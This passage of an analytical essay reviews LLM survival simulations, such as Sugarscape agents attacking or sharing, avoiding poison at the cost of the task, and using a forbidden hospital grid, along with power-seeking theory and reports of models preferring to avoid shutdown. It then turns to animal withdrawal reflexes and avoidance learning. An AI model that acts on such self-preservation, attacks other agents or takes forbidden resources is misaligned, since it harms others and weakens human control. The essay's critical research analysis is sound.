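| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Unlike GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in five runs out of six. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test, so size can't be the only factor.

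Scarcity probably made GPT-4o more aggressive. In a larger world with up to 60 agents and a supply of food, it shared often and attacked only occasionally. But that world also differed from the scarce one in the number of agents and the length of the runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity.

### Giving up the treasure

Across all eight models, agents followed the task in 45 of 48 runs on the safe path and 31 of 48 with the poison. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each fell from six of six runs to two of six. A drop that size could be chance in any one model (p is about 0.06 by Fisher's exact test), but is very unlikely to be chance in all three. GPT-4o-mini failed half the time even on the safe path, so its failures can't all be due to the danger.

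Masumori and Ikegami interpret the result as agents putting survival before the task. However, the models that always complied advanced an average of 6.7 steps with the poison and 12.7 to 14 without it, so they may well have died before reaching the treasure. If so, the agents that entered the poison failed the task too, and the cautious agents gave up nothing by staying out. A better test would use a poison that kills only after the agent has collected the treasure.

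### Later simulations

In the closest follow-up, *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies* (2026), Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini agents in their own version of Sugarscape at six levels of food, with ten runs per setting. Attacks made up about 4–5% of decisions where food was scarcest and 2–3% where it was most plentiful, which supports a modest effect of scarcity.

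The study by Moroni and colleagues is not a replication, and GPT-4o-mini never attacked in the earlier two-agent test. The prompt may explain the difference, because it told the agents that genetic differences make neighbours more aggressive towards each other. Those differences explained less than 0.1% of the variation in attacks, but merely mentioning aggression may have made attacks more likely.

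In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) told their agents to survive. Four copies of a model had to last 13 turns, and could take power from a shared battery or from a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. In 570 runs with 11 models, scarcity significantly changed how often five of the models used the grid. Qwen-2.5-72B used the grid 31.3 times per run when power was scarce and 19.7 times when every agent started with enough power to survive, so survival can't explain those 19.7 uses.

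Two other simulations add conditions that the original lacked. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents know how much energy and lifespan they have left, and one agent whose energy was stolen took some back and called this self-defence. In *The Energy Society* (2026), generating text uses up an agent's resources, so long deliberation shortens its life. Smaller models were unexpectedly resilient when resources were scarce.

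### Why almost any goal gives a reason to survive

An agent may have a reason to protect itself even if its goal has nothing to do with survival. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves, whatever their design, unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses actions by their expected effect on it.
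2. The agent will achieve more of the goal if it continues to exist.
3. The agent knows that something could destroy it and that this would end its work.
4. It can reduce the danger at a price lower than the expected loss.

An agent that meets all four will protect itself. Suppose a gripper's only goal is to fetch parts, and it can fetch one a day for 100 days. A shortcut carries a 10% risk of destroying it, and a detour takes one day. It can expect to fetch 90 parts with the shortcut and 99 with the detour, so it takes the detour. With five days left, the figures are 4.5 and 4, so it takes the shortcut. The robot in an earlier section that faced a fatal fall made the same trade-off.

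Turner, Smith and colleagues made part of this argument precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, suppose an agent can stop now, or continue and then choose one of three outcomes, A, B or C, and each of the four endings has a different reward. For any goal that makes stopping best, swapping the reward for stopping with the reward for A, B or C gives a new goal that makes continuing best. Three goals therefore favour continuing for every one that favours stopping. They proved results of this kind for optimal agents in worlds with a finite number of states, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the results to many agents that are not optimal.

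Counting goals is the weakest part of the argument because it treats all goals alike, while designers and training select particular ones. Turner and colleagues themselves show that an action that gives an agent more power is not always the best choice, since it can be a detour. A trained agent may also not pursue the reward used to train it, and the prediction in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies only to the extent that the agent pursues that reward.

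Premise 2 also fails for some goals. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself to make way for the stronger. If an agent can complete its goal in one last action, that goal gives it no reason to survive the action. Despite these objections, the argument is still fairly strong for a capable agent with a long, open-ended task.

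Unlike everything in the earlier sections, this kind of self-protection needs no harm signal and no experience of harm, so it can work the first time, even when a mistake would be fatal. But the agent has to know about the danger, and it protects only what its goal requires. A gripper that could fetch parts equally well with a burnt pad would have no reason to protect the pad.

The language-model agents also had no reflexes, but some of them stayed out of the poison. This is weak evidence against the view that every autonomous agent needs reflexes. However, the simulation pauses until the model answers, and the researchers described the danger in advance, whereas an agent that touches a hot plate has to react immediately and gets no warning.

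### Imitation, reasoning or later training

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models picked up survival behaviour from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. The effect of the "game" sentence fits this explanation well. The sentence didn't change the energy rules or the result of an attack, but GPT-4o attacked in only one of six runs with it, compared with five of six without it (p ≈ 0.08). The researchers interpret this drop as a sign of genuine survival instincts, but a model would behave the same way if it were continuing a survival story in one case and a game in the other. The prompt also asked agents to describe their "thoughts and feelings" before acting, which encourages the model to write as a character.

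There is better evidence that training text can shape a model's behaviour in general. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding text about well-behaved AI cut a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under threat to a self-preservation trait that researchers can adjust inside a model. This link also fits the idea that the model is playing a character.

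*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) attributes such behaviour to means-end reasoning, arguing that it can be a side effect of pursuing a goal competently. This doesn't explain the poison result very well. The assigned goal gave the agent a reason to go in if it could reach the treasure before dying, and no reason to prefer either choice if it couldn't. Explaining why it stayed out requires another goal, such as being available for later tasks. Moroni and colleagues did find some sensitivity to consequences. Agents attacked in 1.41% of the cases where an attack had a better expected result than foraging, a small but real increase over the 1.03% in other cases.

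Later training, the instruction-following and safety training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could easily explain why models that presumably learned from much the same human writing behave so differently. It might also have taught some models to obey and others to be careful around anything labelled lethal, whether or not they are the ones in danger. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed more preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. The differences between models in the survival simulations are only indirect evidence, because companies change the training text, the model's size and the later training together.

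Imitation combined with later training seems the most likely explanation for the Sugarscape results. Means-end reasoning may matter more in stronger models working on longer tasks.

### Separating the explanations

Two changes to the poison test could separate these explanations. The prompt could describe the same danger without the usual words, by saying that an agent entering "zone K" receives no further turns. It could also call a zone poison but say that it is harmless. A model that imitates stories should react to the word "poison" even when the zone is harmless, while one that reasons about consequences should react to the stated effect.

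The researchers could also use an unfamiliar danger that the agent has to work out. For example, a blue square could double the energy needed for every later move, without any mention of death, so the agent would have to calculate that it would starve before reaching food. They could also vary whether any work remains after the treasure.

To isolate the effect of later training, researchers would need to compare a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with assistants made from it. Masumori and Ikegami, Moroni and colleagues, and Mohammadi and Yavari all used models that had this later training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the test would have to be a log for the model to continue, and the assistants would need the same format.

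| Change to the test | Imitation | Means-end reasoning | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same danger, neutral words | Less avoidance | No change | Less, if training taught caution about the words |
| Harmless zone called poison | Still some avoidance | No avoidance | Still some, for the same reason |
| Unfamiliar danger to work out | Little avoidance | Avoidance, if the model can work it out | Little, unless training taught the reasoning |
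| More work after the treasure | Little change | More avoidance | Little change |
| Base model instead of assistant | Avoidance remains | Remains if the base model can reason well enough | Large change |

None of this would show whether an agent is protecting itself or avoiding deaths in general. The researchers could test this with a control from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026), which gave models the same decision in two roles with opposite interests and again as a neutral judge. In the poison test, the model would decide once for itself and once for another agent. If it kept the other agent out of the poison as often as itself, its caution would have little to do with its own survival.

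Six runs per condition would be far too few to reliably distinguish a compliance rate of one third from one half. That takes about 140 runs per condition, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

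## Animal reflexes and how experience changes them

Unlike the language-model agents, an animal that steps on something sharp has to react immediately, so its first response has to come from a circuit that acts before the brain has processed the signal.

### From skin to muscle

The withdrawal reflex begins with nociceptors, nerve cells whose endings in the skin respond to harmful heat, pressure or chemicals. Their fibres run to the spinal cord, where they excite interneurons (cells that link other nerve cells). The interneurons excite motor neurons, which make muscles pull the limb away. Other cells pass the signal on to the brain, where it can lead to pain, but the muscles can contract before this happens.

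Most of the delay is travelling time. At a typical speed of 15 metres per second, a signal takes 60 milliseconds to cover the 0.9 metres from fingertip to neck. At a typical 50 metres per second, the command takes 6 milliseconds to cover the 0.3 metres back to a shoulder muscle. In Eckert and colleagues' experiment, a shoulder muscle responded after 78 milliseconds, which would leave about 12 for the spinal cord and the muscle. Some fibres are faster than these typical speeds. Researchers usually attribute the human reflex to fairly slow nociceptors, but Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues (2023), in *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses*, point out that human skin also has nociceptors about as fast as touch fibres.

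A mouse has shorter nerves and a faster reflex. *Fast-conducting mechanonociceptors uniquely engage reflexive and affective pain circuitry* used mice with nociceptors that respond to light, and a flash on the paw made the limb withdraw within 20–25 milliseconds. After the researchers cut the spinal cord above the part that controls the hind legs, the mice no longer responded to a brush on the hind paw, but a flash still made them pull the paw back and shake it. They did not move the rest of the body as intact mice do. The spinal cord alone can therefore produce the withdrawal, but the animal's wider reaction depends on the brain.

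The British physiologist Charles Sherrington described the withdrawal reflex in cats as a bending of the leg. But bending can press some patches of skin harder against whatever is hurting them. *Spontaneous Movements during Sleep Guide Spinal Self-organization* (Petersson, 2003) describes later recordings that found a finer arrangement. Each muscle, or small group of muscles with the same action, has its own area of skin. A harmful stimulus there triggers the muscle in proportion to how well the muscle moves that spot away. The reflex therefore depends on a map of the body.

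### Twitches that tune the reflex

Petersson argues that genes would need an enormous amount of information to specify such a map for every body. Young rats start with many wrong connections and correct them over about a week during their first three weeks of life. They can't learn much from injuries, because pups seldom have any at that age. Earlier experiments had found that the correction depends on touch, not nociception.

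The proposed source of the touch is twitching. A sleeping pup's muscles often twitch, and when one muscle lifts a patch of skin off the ground, the touch signal from that patch drops. If something later hurts the patch, that is the muscle to use. In Petersson's computer model, the connection $w$ from a patch of skin to a muscle's reflex cell changes after each twitch by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,y\,(x - y\,w)$$

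Here $y$ is the activity of the reflex cell that started the twitch, $x$ is the activity of the cell that receives signals from the patch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Touch inhibits the receiving cell, so $x$ is high when that patch of skin has lifted out of contact.

Suppose $y$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1. A twitch lifts patch A, where $x$ is 0.8, and presses patch B into the floor, where $x$ is 0.2. If both connections start at 0.5, A's reaches about 0.70 and B's about 0.30 after ten twitches. An injury to patch A would then trigger the muscle more than twice as strongly as the same injury to patch B.

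Petersson simulated six muscle units over 10,000 twitches. The resulting maps had correlations of 0.85–0.94 with the real movement patterns. A version that learned whenever incoming signals were strong enough, whether or not the muscle had just twitched, stayed below 0.4.

Petersson, Waldenström Ellervik and colleagues tested the idea by giving pups false feedback (*Spontaneous muscle twitches during sleep guide spinal self-organization*, 2003). When a camera detected a sudden tail twitch, it triggered a puff of air about 40 milliseconds later. The puff hit the side the tail was moving towards in some pups, as an obstacle would, and the opposite side in others. The pups received this feedback for two hours a day between the ages of 12 and 17 days. Before and after each session, the researchers briefly heated one side of the tail with a laser and counted any movement towards the laser as an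 error.

With the misleading puffs, the error rate rose by an average of 9.2% per session. Puffs on the correct side and puffs unrelated to the twitches had no significant effect, so the air alone can't explain the errors. The lack of improvement with correct puffs counts slightly against the theory, although the simulation had also predicted that false feedback would have the larger effect. The pups also had normal feedback from their twitches for the other 22 hours of the day, which may have left little for the correct puffs to add.

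In adult rats, a week without sensory input leaves the reflex pattern unchanged, which fits Eckert and colleagues' finding that practice hardly affected the human reflex. A reflex can therefore be almost fixed in an adult and still owe its accuracy to earlier learning. The pup learns which muscle moves which patch of skin without being injured. In the robots that learned from a reflex, that reflex had to be correct from the start. An engineer could instead have a robot gently twitch each joint before it is put to work, and set its reflexes from the results.

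### Stronger and weaker reflexes

The sea slug *Aplysia californica* has only about 20,000 neurons, many of them large enough to record from easily. When something touches its siphon, the spout through which it expels water, it pulls in the siphon and gill. *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* describes how repeated stimulation weakens this response and a single shock to the head restores it.

Unlike harmless repetition, which weakens the slug's defensive reflexes, injury strengthens them, especially at the injured spot. Researchers call this sensitisation. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* links it to nociceptors becoming easier to excite and their connections to motor neurons becoming stronger. Attacks by lobsters, which prey on the slugs, also caused sensitisation, but researchers found only the increase in excitability.

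In *Classical conditioning in a simple withdrawal reflex in Aplysia californica*, Carew, Walters and Kandel (1981) paired a cue, a light touch on the siphon, with a strong shock to the tail. Afterward, the touch triggered a larger withdrawal. A shock makes a slug more responsive in general, so a larger response alone would not prove that the slug had linked the two events. The evidence for a link is that the effect depended on the timing of the touch and the shock. Later experiments found that the learning was also specific to the cue paired with the shock and depended on how reliably the cue predicted it.

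Even so, this is a modest form of Pavlovian learning. The light touch already caused a weak withdrawal before training, so training strengthened an existing connection. The gripper could learn this way only if the warning lamp already made it pull back slightly from the start.

### When sensitisation saves an animal

Sensitisation could be a useful adjustment or just a side effect of damage. Crook, Lewis and colleagues (2011) found in *Peripheral injury induces long-term sensitization of defensive responses* that injured squid react more strongly to touch and to visible threats. Crook, Dickson and colleagues (2014) then tested in *Nociceptive Sensitization Reduces Predation Risk* whether sensitisation helps squid survive encounters with black sea bass. Some squid had a minor arm injury and some had none. Some in each group had also received an anaesthetic, which prevented sensitisation in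 the injured squid.

The biology blog NeuroDojo (2014) gives approximate escape rates from the paper's main graph. Uninjured squid escaped about 75% of the time with or without the anaesthetic, so the anaesthetic was not harmful in itself. Injured squid escaped about 50% of the time if they were sensitised and 25% if they were not. Sensitisation therefore recovered about half of the escape rate lost to injury.

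Fish attack wounded squid more often, which makes extra caution worthwhile. Squid sensitised by injury start to flee when the predator is further away, and they release ink more readily. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* lists comparable changes in other species, such as injured fruit flies moving away from heat at a lower temperature. The fly study measured vigilance rather than survival, which the squid study did measure.

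Of the experiments so far, the squid study comes closest to removing one layer of protection from a real animal and counting the deaths. It shows that a reflex whose strength changes can be much better than a fixed one. The experiment did not measure the energy and feeding time that an uninjured squid would presumably waste by fleeing early, so it doesn't show that squid should always be this quick to flee.

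### Learning without a brain

Sensitisation changes how strongly an animal responds, regardless of what the response achieves. In 1962, the biologist Adrian Horridge reported that even a headless cockroach can learn from the results of its own movements. He hung cockroaches in pairs and gave a shock whenever the first animal's leg dropped below a certain level. After about half an hour, the first animal kept its leg raised most of the time.

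Shocks can raise a leg without any learning, because they make muscles contract and may leave the nerves more excitable. Horridge used the second cockroach of each pair to rule out these explanations. It got the same shocks at the same moments as the first, wherever its own leg was. When Horridge later let each animal's leg control its own shocks, the first cockroach did better than the second.

James Grau and colleagues have used the same design with rats. They cut the spinal cord at the level of the upper chest and wait for the animals to recover. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes a set-up in which each rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging down. One rat, called the master, has a wire taped to a paw. Whenever it extends that leg, the wire touches a salt solution, which completes a circuit and shocks a muscle that bends the leg.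 A second, "yoked" rat is shocked whenever the master is, and a third gets no shocks.

Over a 30-minute session, the masters hold the leg up for longer and longer. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* notes that the yoked rats' legs also jerk at each shock, but the jerks do not get longer. In a later test, every rat can control its own shocks. According to *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training*, the masters then learn faster than the rats that had never been shocked, while the yoked rats fail to learn at all. The yoked rats' difficulty learning lasts more than 24 hours. When the spinal injury is a bruise rather than a complete cut, uncontrollable shocks also impair the recovery of walking for more than six weeks.

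In the later test, all the rats got their shocks under the same rule, but the three groups still behaved differently. This largely answers the objection that the masters' earlier shocks were simply more effective because they always came when the leg was extended and had furthest to move.

The spinal cord can therefore learn from the relation between a movement and its outcome, which a plain reflex cannot do. The start of the shock drives this learning, not its end, so the cord seems to associate extension with shock rather than bending with relief. It can also learn only some movements. Its learning therefore falls somewhere between a Pavlovian response and model-free avoidance, which shows that the grades in the first section are not fully separate in animals.

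### Fleeing to a remembered shelter

A mouse flees from a dark spot that expands overhead like a swooping bird, even if it has never met a predator. Vale, Evans and Branco (2017), in *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, studied where mice run. They put mice on a round platform with 20 holes, only one of which led to a shelter, and gave them seven minutes to explore.

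When the spot appeared, the mice reacted after about 0.2 seconds. They turned their heads towards the shelter and ran to it in an almost straight line, even when this took them towards the spot. A threatening sound made them flee every time if they were in the open, but only 6% of the time if they were already in a shelter, so their response depended on where they were as well as on the sound.

The mice relied on memory to find the shelter. When the researchers rotated the edge of the platform, along with the landmarks on it, the mice ran to where the shelter had been. When the researchers removed a shelter from the middle of the platform, the mice still ran to the middle and stopped, sometimes for up to 15 seconds, although mice normally dislike being there. A single visit to the shelter, as short as 18 seconds, was enough to guide an accurate escape.

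Vale and colleagues also moved the shelter to the opposite side and waited for each of nine mice to find it. At the next alarm, four mice ran to the new shelter. The other five ran to the old place, and four of those then went straight to the new one. When no shelter was open, most mice froze instead of running. They fled again after the researchers reopened the shelter.

Vale and colleagues suggest that this escape could count as model-based. The evidence is quite good for the choice of destination, since four mice changed it before any escape to the old place had failed. The run itself is less flexible, because a mouse that stops in the empty middle of the platform has followed a remembered direction and distance without checking that the shelter is still there.

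According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, the brain combines the inborn and learned parts of an escape. The superior colliculus, a region in the midbrain, helps to start the escape. It receives a signal from the cortex with the shelter's direction relative to the animal's body, so the colliculus can direct the turn immediately.

Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, note that exploring is usually too dangerous for an animal under mortal threat. The mice partly avoid this problem by exploring while nothing is chasing them and learning the way to safety. When a threat comes, their inborn response uses what they learned.

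### Learning not to flee

A mouse that flees every harmless shadow loses time it could spend feeding. It can learn to stay, but fleeing hinders this learning because a mouse in its shelter never finds out what would have happened outside. In *Overwriting an instinct* (Mederos, Blakely and colleagues, 2025), mice that could reach a shelter often kept fleeing a high-contrast spot through many repetitions and several sessions. The EPFL arm and the fearful agent of Lipton and colleagues could get stuck for the same reason.

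Researchers can speed up the learning by blocking the way to the shelter and starting with faint spots. In *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*, 59 mice saw 24 spots of gradually increasing contrast from behind a partition. Afterwards, they did not flee in 171 of 177 tests. Mederos and colleagues used a similar method and traced the learning through the brain.

The researchers focused on two brain regions. The first is a group of higher visual areas in the cortex, which process visual input after the primary visual cortex. The second is the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a deeper region of mostly inhibitory cells that can block escape by reducing activity in the superior colliculus. The researchers used light to switch cells in these regions on or off, or destroyed them, in groups of 6 to 11 mice.

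| Intervention | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silence the higher visual areas | Before learning | Mice flee as usual |
| Silence the higher visual areas | During learning | Mice fail to learn and keep fleeing |
| Silence the higher visual areas | After learning | Mice still stay put |
| Silence the vLGN | After learning | Mice flee again, but only while it is silent |
| Activate the vLGN cells that receive input from the higher visual areas | Before learning | Mice flee much less |
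| Destroy those vLGN cells | Before learning | Mice learn less well |

The higher visual areas are therefore necessary for learning to stay, but the memory seems to be stored further down, in the vLGN. During learning, the vLGN cells that receive input from these areas start responding more strongly to the spot. Mederos and colleagues attribute this to endocannabinoids, signalling chemicals that weaken the inhibition these cells receive. The inborn escape circuit remains in place, but the vLGN learns to suppress it, so a mouse flees again as soon as the vLGN stops firing.

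In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed mice harmless looming spots over six days, and the mice stopped freezing or running for shelter. Their responses were still low three weeks later, and were also low in an unfamiliar arena. Learned fears that have faded usually return after a delay or in a new place, so this change to an inborn response was unusually persistent.

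The researchers then paired the spot with a shock to the feet. A day later, the mice froze again when they saw the spot, though they did not run for shelter significantly more. Activity in the superior colliculus and the periaqueductal gray, another midbrain region that drives escape, had fallen during the harmless trials and did not recover. The renewed fear depended on cells in the hippocampus that the original, inborn fear did not need, so it looks like a new learned response rather than a return of the old one. Inborn fear still mattered, because the same procedure did not make mice afraid of a dimming spot that had never frightened them.

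This flexibility is risky because a mouse that has learned to ignore shadows everywhere may also ignore a hawk and be killed before it can relearn the fear. Neither experiment exposed the mice to a predator, so the results don't show whether learning to stay would be a net benefit in the wild.

### Crabs that leave a shelter

In 2013, Barry Magee and Robert Elwood published an experiment on shore crabs, which prefer dark hiding places to bright light. They gave each crab ten trials in a brightly lit chamber with two dark shelters, one of which always delivered a shock. Crabs shocked in the second trial were more likely to choose the other shelter in the third. Many also walked out of the shelter during a shock, and more did so in later trials, although this meant entering the light.

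A withdrawal reflex could explain why a crab leaves during a shock, but not why it chooses the other shelter next time. Magee and Elwood therefore considered their results consistent with a key criterion for pain. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* also describes evidence of more than reflexes in crayfish. After repeated shocks, they show a fairly long-lasting state that resembles anxiety, and a drug that reduces anxiety in people also reduces this state. According to the review, the main function of pain is to provide this kind of lasting protection.

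Sceptics can reply that an animal may learn to avoid harm without feeling anything. The rats with severed spinal cords are a strong example, because their cords learned to avoid shocks with no connection to the brain. Avoidance learning therefore can't prove that a crab feels pain, although it does counter the claim that a crab only has reflexes. Lasting anxiety and a willingness to accept other disadvantages to escape a shock strengthen the case for pain, but either could also, in principle, occur without feeling.

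The final test in the crab experiment showed that the animals had learned which way to turn, not which shelter was dangerous. When Magee and Elwood swapped the visual patterns above the two shelters, the crabs' choices didn't change. But when they released crabs facing the opposite way, the crabs tended to enter the shelter that had given the shocks.

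## Animal experiments on learned avoidance

A crab that turns away from the shelter where it got a shock may do so because turning prevents another shock, or only because it has come to fear one side of the chamber. An experimenter can tell these apart by giving two groups the same warning and letting only one group prevent the harm. Brogden, Lipman and Culler (1938), in *The Rôle of Incentive in Conditioning and Extinction*, did this with guinea pigs in a rotating cage. A tone came shortly before a shock that made the animals run. Running during the tone cancelled the shock for one group, while the animals in the other group were shocked whatever they did.

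Guinea pigs that could prevent a shock by running when they heard a tone were running at every tone after about eight days. Those that were shocked after every tone, whether or not they ran, never came close to that. If running were only a Pavlovian response, the animals that were always shocked should have done better, because for them the tone was always paired with a shock. Walter Hunter had reported a similar difference in rats in 1935.

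Punishment may partly explain why the first group ran so little. A guinea pig in that group that ran at the tone got a shock while it was running. When Fred Sheffield repeated the experiment in 1948, running became rarer after trials in which the shock had interrupted it. But punishment doesn't explain why the second group kept running when no shock followed.

A rat presses a lever for food because food arrives after the press. A guinea pig that runs in time gets no shock, but it also gets no shock for most of the day, whatever it is doing. Lloyd and Dayan call the question of how the absence of an event can reward an action "perhaps the most venerable puzzle" about learning from harm. Most answers involve something that does happen when the animal responds.

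### Relief from fear

In 1947, the American psychologist Orval Hobart Mowrer proposed the two-factor theory. The first factor is Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns to fear a buzzer that comes before shocks. The second is instrumental conditioning, in which relief from that fear rewards an action that ends the buzzer or takes the animal away from it. On this theory, the animal acts to escape the buzzer, and avoiding the shock is only a by-product.

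Neal Miller published good evidence for the second factor in 1948. He gave rats shocks in a white compartment, then stopped the shocks permanently. The rats still learned to turn a wheel that opened a door to a black compartment. When he disconnected the wheel, they learned to press a bar instead. Since there were no more shocks to prevent, leaving the white compartment must have been rewarding in itself.

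In 1956, Leon Kamin separated the two consequences of a successful response by training four groups of rats.

| Response ends the warning | Response prevents the shock | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Most |
| Yes | No | Intermediate |
| No | Yes | Intermediate |
| No | No | Least |

Ending the warning clearly helped the animals learn, as Mowrer's theory predicts. But preventing the shock also helped, even when the warning continued. The theory treats preventing the shock as a by-product of ending the warning, so it should have made no difference on its own. In *Avoidance learning*, Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) cite other experiments in which animals learned readily even though their response did not end the warning.

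### Dogs that kept jumping

Two-factor theory also predicts that successful avoidance will weaken over time. Each time the animal responds in time, the warning comes without a shock, so the animal's fear should fade. Less fear means less relief from responding, so the response should fade too.

Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne tested dogs in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier about as high as the dog's shoulder. A warning came ten seconds before a very strong shock, which a dog could avoid by jumping the barrier in that time. In their 1953 experiment, most dogs needed only a few shocks to learn this. Solomon, Kamin and Wynne then switched the shock off, but the dogs went on jumping, one of them on 650 trials in a row. The neural networks of Lipton and colleagues, by contrast, forgot a danger once they had learned to avoid it.

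The dogs' persistence is weaker evidence against Mowrer than it seems. A trained dog jumped within a second or two of the warning's start, and such short exposures may hardly reduce fear, as Solomon and Wynne themselves suggested in 1954. Settling the question required measuring fear separately from jumping.

In an experiment that Oleson and Cheer review, Kamin, Brimer and Black (1963) tested how rats' fear of a warning signal changes as they get better at avoiding the shock that follows it. They first taught rats to press a lever for food. The rats then learned to avoid shock in a shuttle box until they had succeeded 1, 3, 9 or 27 times in a row. Finally, the researchers played the warning while the rats were pressing the food lever and measured how much they slowed down, since a frightened rat stops working for food. The warning disrupted pressing less in rats that had avoided 27 shocks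 in a row than in those that had avoided nine, so the most practised rats were less afraid. Dogs also seem to relax as they become good at avoiding shock.

The response doesn't weaken as fear of the warning does, which counts against Mowrer's explanation. The 27-success group still feared the warning somewhat, so a little relief might be enough to sustain the response, but the response should still weaken as the fear declines.

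More recent work suggests that a history of avoidance does not make fear itself unusually durable. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports three experiments comparing rats that had learned to avoid shock by using a platform with yoked partners that could not avoid it. When the cue later came without shocks, both groups lost their fear of it at a similar rate, whether or not the platform was there. The one difference was that, in the first experiment, the cue disturbed the avoiders more on the first day, as measured by how much they stopped pressing a lever. So if avoidance lasts, it is probably more because of what the animal has learned about its response than because its fear persists.

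### Avoidance without a warning

Mowrer's theory requires a warning signal to cause the fear. In 1953, Murray Sidman trained rats without one. The rats received brief shocks at regular intervals, and each press of a lever postponed the next shock. They learned to press. If shocks come every 5 seconds and a press postpones the next one for 20 seconds, a rat that never presses gets 12 shocks a minute, while one that presses every 15 seconds gets none.

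Supporters of two-factor theory replied that the passage of time can act as a warning. If shocks never come within 20 seconds of a press, a rat could become more afraid as those seconds pass, and pressing again would relieve the fear. This is plausible, because rats often press late in the interval.

Herrnstein and Hineline (1966), in *Negative reinforcement as shock-frequency reduction*, removed the regular timing as well. Shocks came at random, and a press only lowered their rate. Typically, the chance of a shock was 30% every two seconds, or about nine shocks a minute. After a press it fell to 10%, or about three a minute, until the next shock restored the higher rate. A shock could still come immediately after a press. Even so, Herrnstein and Hineline obtained 15 learning curves from 16 rats. Some rats began pressing more at once and others only after a long delay, and the increase could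 be sudden or gradual. They argued that a lower rate of shock is enough to reward a response, and that fear isn't needed.

The explanation that animals act to lower the rate of shock has a problem, because a lower rate also means a longer average wait for the next shock. In *Negative reinforcement without shock reduction*, Hineline (1970) found that rats would press a lever to delay shocks even when this did not reduce their number. For example, a shock might come 8 seconds into each 20-second cycle, or 18 seconds into it if the rat presses, so the rat gets three shocks a minute either way. The rats pressed steadily when this only delayed the shocks, but did not keep pressing when it also made them more frequent.

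The discount factor from the first section can explain the first result. If later harm counts for 10% less with each second, a shock of −10 is worth −4.3 now if it comes after 8 seconds, but only −1.5 if it comes after 18. But an animal that discounts so steeply should also accept quite a few extra shocks for a delay. Hineline's second result suggests that rats consider both how soon shocks come and how many there are.

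### Safety signals and expectations

Another answer is that a successful response produces a signal of safety, and safety is rewarding. The signal can be a light or tone that never comes with a shock, the sight of another compartment, or the feeling of having made the movement. Robert Rescorla and Vincent LoLordo showed that dogs learn about such signals. As Krypotos and colleagues describe, the dogs jumped a barrier when they heard a tone that had come with shocks, and held back when they heard one that had signaled no shock.

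Holding back during a safety signal shows that the signal can reduce fear, but not that an animal will work to produce the signal. *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* reports a more direct test. Rats had two levers that prevented shocks, but only one also produced a sound that signaled safety. They preferred that lever, even after the shocks had stopped. Rats also learn bar pressing more quickly when it gives them access to a safe place than when it only cancels the shock.

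This account easily explains the behaviour of Sidman's rats, because pressing always began a safe period, and the feel of pressing could have signalled it. It can also explain the behaviour of Herrnstein and Hineline's rats if a signal of *relative* safety is enough. But if an unseen feeling inside the animal can always serve as the signal, just as the passage of time could always serve as Mowrer's warning, it is hard to think of a result that would refute either theory.

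In 1973, Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed a simpler idea that earlier behaviourists had ruled out. An animal prefers not to be shocked, and it learns to expect no shock if it responds and a shock if it doesn't. The absence of a shock can then affect its behaviour because it had expected one. This explains very well why the dogs kept jumping after the experimenter turned off the shock. Each jump confirmed that jumping prevented a shock, and as long as a dog kept jumping, it never tested what would happen if it didn't.

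Seligman and Johnston's theory also suggests a way to reduce avoidance. If the experimenter blocks the jump and no shock comes, the dog's expectation that staying put leads to shock turns out to be wrong, and the dog should stop jumping. Blocking the response does make animals less likely to avoid later, although fear that had faded returns while the response is unavailable. Krypotos and colleagues point out that the theory could not explain this return, because it treated fear as a Pavlovian process separate from expectations. The theory also treated all responses as equally easy to learn, which they are not.

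### The actor and the critic

Reinforcement learning can express much of this in a few equations. In an actor-critic agent, such as the simulated prey's model-free controller, a critic learns the value of each state from prediction errors, and an actor uses the same errors to adjust its preference for each action. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* notes that models of this kind combine two-factor theory with expectancy theories, since the critic learns what the cue predicts and the actor learns how to respond.

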